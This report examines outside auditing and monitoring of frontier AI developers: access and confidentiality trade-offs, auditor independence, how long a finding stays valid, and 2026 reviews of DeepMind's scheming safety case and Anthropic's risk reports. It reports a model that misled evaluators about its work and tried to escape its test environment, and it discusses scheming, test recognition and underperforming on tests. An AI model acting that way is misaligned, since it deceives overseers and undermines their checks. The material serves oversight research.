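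Access has nevertheless deepened. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord presented by President Trump. In it, they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess safety practices. CNBC noted that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to.

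In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This access goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, which requires white-box access and authority to examine anything.

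OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive resources including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they break a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to some staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI therefore offers some of the material included in AAL-2, but not that level's examination of the company as a whole.

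Under the code of practice that accompanies Europe's AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should let external evaluators test those models free of charge, as Fortune (2026) reported. Signing the code is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues add that the duty to allow this testing depends on whether a developer can find qualified assessors.

### Protecting secrets and what it costs

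Developers have good reasons to limit monitors' access. A monitor's computers may be easier to attack than the developer's, and a monitor that works for several companies could accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

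To keep documents inside the company, a monitor can read them on the developer's premises, or on a device that the developer supplies and monitors, without taking copies away. Two METR employees and a contractor worked this way for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days at OpenAI. This arrangement makes findings less credible, because nobody else can repeat the analysis and the monitor can't return to the evidence when someone disputes a finding. The developer may also be able to see what the monitor searched for. If the developer has to preserve everything the monitor read, a regulator can at least re-examine it later.

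Restricted teams limit the number of people who know a secret. A few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or the developer divides it among auditors so that none of them holds all of it. Companies use similar "clean teams" when they consider a merger. Under either arrangement, the colleagues who write the audit's overall conclusion depend on summaries and may miss a danger that arises from the combination of two parts. The audit loses less credibility if the lead auditor belongs to the restricted team.

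Publishing a redacted report lets the public see a shortened version while the board and regulators read the full text. Public readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result, but an auditor who has read both versions can tell them whether the cuts matter. METR began its account of the OpenAI investigation by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement lets readers rely on the auditor instead of the company, so its reliability depends on the auditor's independence.

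Technical tools may eventually reduce these drawbacks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a protected part of a chip, so that neither the developer nor the evaluator sees the other's secrets, but only with small models not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, still need too much computing power to use at scale. Most readers couldn't check either method themselves and would have to trust the specialists who did.

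Monitors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and report that companies often decline to rule out training on it. Auditors can add distinctive marker text to their tests, which helps them detect later whether a model has learned from the tests.

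### How long a conclusion stays valid

A finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, safeguards and tools. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted it as the developer's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, the developer would release about 30 models between two annual audits. Seven weeks is a short period to project from, but even at half that pace there would be about 15.

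A full audit of every model would be too slow and expensive. For a single developer, thirty AAL-1 audits a year would cost $9 million to $18 million at the estimated prices. If each took three weeks, they would occupy almost two teams all year. The next model would usually appear before the report on the last one was finished, and about seven would appear during a three-month AAL-2 audit.

Auditors can record what each conclusion depends on and, when something changes, repeat only the work it affects. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Releases, training runs and incidents would trigger their own reviews, and automated tools would monitor settings and behaviour for changes. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require of large frontier developers from 2028, is best suited to the slow-moving matters.

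Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on how big a change has to be before it triggers a review. One way to set the threshold is to start from the safety margin. Suppose an auditor considers a model dangerous if it scores 50 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill, and the test can be wrong by 4 points in either direction. The audited model scored 40. Any later model that scores above 46 should get a fresh review, because its true score might be 50 or more.

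Now suppose each new model scores 2 points more than the one before, so the next four score 42, 44, 46 and 48. The fourth triggers a review, seven weeks after the audit. If the developer compared each model only with its predecessor, it would see four small increases and never call the auditor. Each new model therefore needs a short test against the fixed limit, early enough before release to allow a full review if the score is too high.

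Some releases need a new review whatever their score. A new model may have tools that the audited one lacked, such as one for acting on real websites. The developer may have weakened a safeguard that the audit's conclusion relied on, or begun to use the model internally with fewer restrictions. A cheaper version with a lower score and the same tools and safeguards needs only the short test.

An incident should trigger a review when it contradicts something the auditor relied on, even if it did little harm. For example, Anthropic ran tests on models that it wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. An auditor who had relied on that isolation would have been wrong from the day of the configuration error, and should withdraw the conclusion from that date, not from the day someone noticed the error. The auditor should also tell everyone who used the conclusion.

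A conclusion should lapse as soon as one of its conditions fails. It also needs an expiry date, because some changes go unnoticed. In the example, the trend uses up the safety margin in seven weeks, so the auditor could let the conclusion about hacking expire after six weeks unless new short tests support it. A conclusion about how the company decides on releases could last a year, or until the company changes the procedure. When a conclusion lapses, the system may still be safe, but no auditor vouches for it. A public register of each conclusion's status would keep developers from advertising expired ones.

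### Independence as four choices

Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the monitor's independence. That independence depends on who selects the monitor, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work and who controls publication. A developer that gives up one of these powers can still influence the result through the others.

| | Developer decides | Developer shares control | Others decide |
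|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Hires any monitor it likes | Picks from a list of accredited monitors | A regulator or oversight body assigns the monitor |
| **Payment** | Pays a fee that it can withdraw | Pays a fixed fee for several years, whatever the result | A pooled fund, insurer, regulator or charity pays |
| **Scope** | Writes the questions | Chooses the area; the monitor chooses the questions | The monitor can pursue any concern |
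| **Publication** | Approves the report | Removes defined secrets; the monitor can object publicly | The monitor decides; the regulator gets the full text |

#### Selection and accreditation

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which worries experts Reuters consulted. Companies could shop for a lenient auditor. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency hesitated to award the top rating, the bank went to a competitor. The government had certified the agencies, so Scholl doubts that licensing AI auditors would prevent the same outcome.

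This is a strong argument against letting developers choose among licensed auditors. It is weaker where a regulator assigns the auditor, because being lenient would not win the auditor more business. But a regulator can only assign auditors if there are enough qualified people, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI.

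Accreditation could help increase the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional certificates for specialities such as cybersecurity or biological risks. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor. A certificate shows that auditors are competent, but not whether they would report a problem if it might lose them a client.

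Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. An equivalent for AI would set standards, repeat some audits with the same access the original auditors had, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To protect the body from capture, its funding would come from diverse sources, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, and many of its members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The accounting board has not fixed auditing in its own field, where its inspectors have repeatedly found lax and overly procedural audits.

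One warning sign is that a developer replaces its monitor soon after a critical report. Another is that it refuses to name the monitor, since outsiders then can't check for conflicts of interest.

#### Payment

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an unfavourable audit put the consulting fees at risk too. Rules in other industries therefore separate auditing from consulting and often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each of them below 15%. Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit may be necessary for AI auditors because so few companies develop frontier AI.

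Charitable funding lets a monitor work without charging the companies it assesses. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies do give it access and free use of their models. A monitor funded this way can still lose its access, and without access it can't do the same work.

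With pooled funding, every developer pays a levy into a common fund, and an independent body uses the money to commission audits. A developer that receives a bad report pays the same levy the next year and can't move the money to a friendlier auditor. The industry could still lobby for a low levy or try to influence the independent body. Insurers could also fund audits, because they want accurate estimates of the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any of these models but called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

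Auditors can also have personal stakes. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company and not move directly between working for it and auditing it. If former employees have knowledge that nobody else has, they can advise on a narrow technical question while someone else leads. An assessor should be suspicious when an auditor also sells advice to the developer or when its staff regularly leave for jobs there.

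#### Scope

A developer can permit a rigorous audit and still avoid difficult questions by keeping the scope narrow. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether attackers could make one of its models dangerous by training it further. OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope, and METR made 17. Under the November 2026 agreement, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

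Narrow audits are useful if everyone describes them as narrow. It is a sign of failure when a developer cites a review of one training run as proof that the whole company is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most and do more to protect companies than people. A law or regulator can set a minimum scope to prevent this, and monitors should be free to extend it when they find something unexpected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

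#### Publication

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report on these experiments before publication. Anthropic has reserved a similar right in its most limited partnerships, including one with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. METR's current agreement with Anthropic gives METR more independence. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can question a redaction in public without revealing the content. Four companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in a report it published in May 2026, but they had no editorial control.

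OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research allows OpenAI to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence from its own staff, which matters most when staff contradict management.

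Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a monitor's draft report. An oversight body can compare the draft with the final version to see whether the company also softened the conclusions. Other signs of failure are redactions that mostly remove bad news, and reports that appear only after the release they were supposed to inform.

### What internal audit does better, and where it stops

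A developer's own auditors can start before there is a model to test. They know how the company stores its records and which systems depend on one another, and can ask an engineer a question the same day. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explain that internal audits let developers check data and code and improve a system step by step before deployment. When outsiders audit a system only after deployment, harm can spread before repairs are made.

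Internal teams usually have more resources too. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, sometimes get only days, and have a fraction of the developer's computing power and staff. They may spend much of that time learning what an internal auditor already knows.

The same closeness limits what internal auditors can achieve. They depend on the company for their careers, and managers can overrule them or postpone their work. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not see internal audits as credible and independent, partly because methods vary between companies and partly because companies rarely share the results. Boeing's experience suggests that this distrust can be justified. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority to Boeing that the company certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes,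 in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. When technical experts raised concerns, managers often overruled them.

Outside auditors who use a developer's internal work can check it by repeating a random sample. Suppose a developer ran 200 safety tests and misreported ten of them. An auditor who repeats 20 tests has about a two in three chance of picking at least one of the ten, and one who repeats 50 has about a 95% chance. These figures hold only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list of tests. If the developer chooses the sample, or leaves the ten tests off the list, the auditor may find nothing wrong.

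## What outside reviewers added to internal assessments

Outside monitoring is worth more if it finds things that a developer's own staff miss. Three reviews from 2026 provide a partial test of whether it does. A group of safety engineers and AI researchers examined an argument that Google DeepMind had published about one of its models, and METR twice examined Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. Both companies had already concluded that the danger was small, so readers can compare their conclusions with the reviewers'.

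Outside reviewers can uncover facts the company did not know, show that known facts do not support its conclusion, or tell the public something the company knew but had not stated plainly. In the cases here, they mostly exposed weak arguments and unclear public statements. Judging by the published versions, they uncovered few facts that the companies did not already have.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

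A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, so the company did not have to take on the harder task of proving that the model had no such goals.

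DeepMind first argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities and so could not cause severe harm by scheming. If a model could cause such harm without one of the abilities, poor scores on tests of that ability would not be reassuring.

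Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. They relied on published documents and had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end.

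Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then applied Assurance 2.0, a method engineers use to examine safety arguments about critical systems. They worked out their own routes by which the model could cause severe harm and developed four in detail. Two members went through every element of the argument looking for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine it if correct. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case.

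The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for support for it. This made them more likely to find real weaknesses, but it also means that their paper is not a neutral estimate of how dangerous the model was.

#### The main objections

Several objections were that DeepMind had not made clear what it was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment" but did not explain whether this meant its own researchers or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written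 it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in which ordinary controls failed to prevent severe harm, even though nobody used stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

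The CrowdStrike failure is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that neither accident was severe enough, since its earlier work defined severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity. The strength of this objection therefore depends on a definition that DeepMind left out of the safety case.

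The reviewers also objected to the tests. They judged how strongly a result supported a claim by asking whether the result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Suppose a model that lacks a skill fails a test 95% of the time, and a model that has the skill still fails 60% of the time because the test only loosely resembles real work. Someone who considered both possibilities equally likely before the test should raise their estimate that the model lacks the skill only from 50% to 61% after it fails, even though the result looks reassuring.

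Barrett and colleagues graded DeepMind's evidence in words, because any numbers would have been highly subjective. They found moderate support for the conclusion that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the conclusion that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not proved that the model was trying its best on the tests.

Two of the counter-cases raised concerns beyond the tests themselves. One argued that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying how it would work. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more output than anyone can review, and tired or hurried supervisors make mistakes. The other argued that product tests alone can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the organisation and its processes. This matches Hohma and Lütge's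 view that both the development process and the finished system deserve attention.

#### What DeepMind already knew, and what changed

DeepMind's staff had foreseen some of this criticism. They had listed several possible defeaters of the safety case but judged that it would still hold in the near future. The reviewers' counter-case about human oversight builds on that list. Barrett and colleagues call other concerns new, but only DeepMind could say whether someone inside the company had already raised them and lost the argument.

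The main text of Barrett and colleagues' paper mentions no reply from DeepMind to their objections and no revision of the safety case. The review came too late to affect the model's release, since the model card (the summary DeepMind publishes with a model) dates from June 2025 and the review from April 2026. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and say the gaps reflect the state of the field.

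#### Lessons for later reviews

Much of the four person-months went into reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of how harm could occur. With closer contact, the reviewers say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Anyone who commissions a review can avoid this waste by checking before it starts that the developer has supplied:

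- the decision that the safety case is meant to support
- definitions of the harm and of the system, including its tools and safeguards
- a description of who will use the system and who will oversee them
- the developer's own analysis of hazards and its view of the weakest parts of the argument
- the length of time for which the conclusion holds, and what observed behaviour would end it earlier

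The last item matters because developers work to improve some of the abilities that this kind of safety case assumes a model lacks. Situational awareness, for example, makes a model more useful.

Reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, and individually before discussing them as a group. Otherwise they may overlook the same things as the developer or each other. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who have to keep evidence secret at least disclose that it exists and explain its role in the argument. They found the formal weighing of evidence less useful. It made two reviewers think more carefully, but its outputs did not directly help.

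A single round of criticism took four person-months. A developer that answers the criticism and submits a revised case would need further rounds, and Barrett and colleagues leave open how these could fit into a commercial release schedule.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic concern the company's assessment of its own risks, the *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The report has a long section on misalignment, in which a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developer intended. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

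In February, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, it raised the rating because its model Claude Mythos 5 had, among other things, misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment during controlled tests. Internal controls had therefore found troubling behaviour, and the company had changed its assessment, before METR published its review.

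Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are likely to stop many of the harms misalignment could cause. The company also listed limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It included Claude's assessment of the argument, but this is an internal control like the rest.

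Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They began under older terms, before Anthropic gave METR staff access to its internal systems. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication.

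#### The same conclusion for a different reason

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

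The reason the risk is low affects how long that conclusion will hold, which a reader would miss if they learned only that METR and Anthropic agreed. The risk may stay low as models improve if good alignment training and reliable safeguards are keeping it low, but if the reason is limited capability, each improvement weakens the conclusion. Models that would need 12 more months to become dangerous at the old pace of progress would need only six if that pace doubled.

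METR also lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, the checks meant to catch a model misbehaving inside the company. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did disclose some problems, including a case, covered by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

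Anthropic already had the withheld examples, since METR read them in the company's own report. METR added an independent judgment of them and told the public that the redacted passages made the monitoring look worse. Outsiders would have had no reason to think so without the review.

#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to the wording and improved part of their methodology after feedback from the company, but kept all their conclusions. Neither side is known to have attributed any change in Anthropic's monitoring to the review.

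Earlier reviews had a more visible effect on what Anthropic wrote. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. The first version was dated 11 February. METR received the second on 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match it.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that this model posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report. METR still judged in the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. A developer can thus revise a document during a review without resolving the reviewers' main objection.

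### METR's November assessment of research speed

METR's next task was to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. Outsiders find the speedup hard to judge because most of the research happens inside a few companies.

METR's staff worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They had much deeper access than for the October review. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring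 the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

#### How METR measured the acceleration

METR estimated that Anthropic's best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

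METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration.

Staff reports supported this judgement but were hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model felt, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure and a doubling of overall progress could both be right. If AI makes 55% of the work needed for a better model 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long as before, because the unchanged work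 alone takes 45% of the original time.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not extend to messier work. METR also cautioned that the figure could be too high if the data understated Anthropic's earlier progress. METR's staff disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

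METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. A team with less time or access might have published one of those earlier views.

#### An earlier report that understated the speed

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about research speed in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered by the report was low, but said these models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

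METR and Anthropic disagreed partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its public August report, said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its speed. In the private version, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

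An acceleration of 1.97 is short of a factor of 2, but the difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. Readers of the public version had no way to know how small the difference was. Anthropic's analysts had written the figures down, and the outside reviewers found a gap between what the company knew and what it told the public. An internal team could have noticed the same gap, but it would have had to persuade the company to correct its own report.

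#### What the company had already disclosed

Anthropic had published some evidence of acceleration before METR's assessment appeared. thezvi notes that about six weeks earlier, the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and of about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. METR's estimate rose to 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models that Anthropic used internally. thezvi writes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once but its rate had not changed.

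The assessment seems to have surprised METR more than Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. Outside confirmation was still valuable because the public no longer had to rely only on the word of a company about to sell shares.

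#### Redactions and Anthropic's reasons

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss.

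Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said the information was also commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR.

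This is a plausible safety reason, and it also serves the company's commercial interest. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. A second reviewer with confidential access could check METR's interpretation without publishing the secrets.

#### The threshold statement

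Under Anthropic's safety policy, a threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. After reading the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

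The timing does not show that METR's work caused the statement. Anthropic had been studying its own acceleration for months. When METR published, McCandlish said a company report on where Anthropic stood against the policy would follow within weeks. Anthropic was also about to go public, which gave it its own reasons to disclose such matters.

### The three cases compared

| | DeepMind's safety case | Misalignment at Anthropic | Research speed at Anthropic |
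|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers** | Barrett and colleagues | Jurkovic and colleagues, METR | METR |
| **Company's claim** | Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | AI speeds up research, but not yet by a factor of 2; catastrophic risk is low |
| **Access** | Published documents; one clarification | Internal version of the risk report | Extensive internal data; about 15 interviews |
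| **Time** | About four person-months over three months | Not given; "relatively lightweight" | About 11 weeks |
| **Main findings** | Unclear claim; doubtful first step; tests say little about real use | Risk probably low, mainly because capability is limited; monitoring weaker than it looked | Progress about twice as fast; August report understated the acceleration |
| **What the company already had** | A list of some possible defeaters | The examples that lowered METR's opinion | The figures that METR used |
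| **Company's reply** | None in the paper's main text | Feedback on wording and method; no redactions | Agreed with many conclusions; redacted most of the key evidence |
| **Known change** | None | None attributed to the review | Threshold statement five days later, with no evidence that METR caused it |

Barrett and colleagues had the least access but raised the most fundamental objections, because readers can find flaws in an argument from its text alone. But they could not tell from published documents how DeepMind had used the safety case or what other evidence it had. METR needed private material to discover that Anthropic's public statements about its monitoring and research speed had given too favourable an impression.

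This suggests starting a check with a review of the written argument, which takes comparatively few resources and requires little confidential information. Deeper access is most useful for questions that reviewers cannot answer from the argument alone, and for comparing the company's public statements with its internal documents.

### A fairer test of internal and outside checks

Three cases at two companies are too few to show how often outsiders find something important. The companies also made all three possible. Anthropic invited METR and could have vetoed the October review. DeepMind published its safety case and agreed to clarify it. Companies with more to hide are less likely to invite reviewers or publish safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues worry that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a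 majority of the company's board, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report.

The disagreements don't prove that the outside reviewers were right. Nobody has yet established how well Anthropic's monitoring works or whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had the abilities that DeepMind thought it lacked. Nobody knows what the internal teams would have found later, either. For example, Anthropic staff noticed the fourth security incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Without METR's request, they might have found it a month later or not at all.

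A developer and its reviewers could get better evidence of what a review adds by keeping separate lists of faults. Before the review begins, the internal team gives a third party a dated list of every fault it knows about. The reviewers make their own list before seeing the internal one. If the internal team lists 20 faults, the reviewers list 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the reviewers found five new faults and missed ten that the internal team already knew about.

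The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both groups missed. The outsiders found half of the internal team's 20 faults. If they also found half of the faults the internal team missed, their 15 are half of the total, which is therefore about 30. Together the two groups found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the same obvious faults. To account for that, the third party could plant a few known faults of varying difficulty in the test records and count how many each group finds.

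## Designing the power to intervene

A monitor's finding changes an AI system only if someone can make the developer act on it. Public bodies often lack that power. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), eleven of the jurisdictions studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Union's can act on what it finds.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) asks four questions about any power to stop a technology: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. A working design also needs a deadline, a way to appeal and a condition for starting again. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

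### Seven interventions in order of force

Outside interventions can range in force from asking a question to stopping a company's development work. The table gives a possible design for each step. The oversight body could be a regulator, or a panel that the developer has agreed by contract to obey. The deadlines are examples, and a law or contract would set its own.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal | Ends when |
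|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand an answer** | Records are missing or contradict each other | The monitor | 5 working days | To the oversight body, over relevance or confidentiality | The monitor has checked the answer |
| **Require a correction** | The monitor confirms a fault with a known fix | The oversight body | 30 days | Within 10 days; work on undisputed faults continues | The system passes the test it failed |
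| **Attach a condition** | The risk is acceptable only with an extra safeguard | The oversight body | Before release, or 14 days for a system in use | Within 10 days; the condition stays in force | Tests show that the safeguard is no longer necessary |
| **Delay a release** | Evidence the release depends on is missing or unfavourable | The oversight body | Immediate, with a review every 14 days | Decision within 7 days; the delay continues | The monitor confirms the new evidence |
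| **Restrict use** | Certain uses or users create a serious danger | The regulator | 1 to 7 days, depending on the danger | Decision within 14 days; the restriction continues | The fix works for those uses |
| **Withdraw a system** | Serious harm is happening or imminent, and no restriction would prevent it | The regulator | Immediate, with a safe shutdown | Independent panel or court, within 14 days | Outsiders validate the fix; access returns in stages |
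| **Stop development** | Training or internal use is itself dangerous, or the developer keeps breaking orders | The regulator, with confirmation by a court | Immediate pause; hearing within 14 days | To a higher court; the pause continues | Outsiders verify new safeguards; work restarts in stages |

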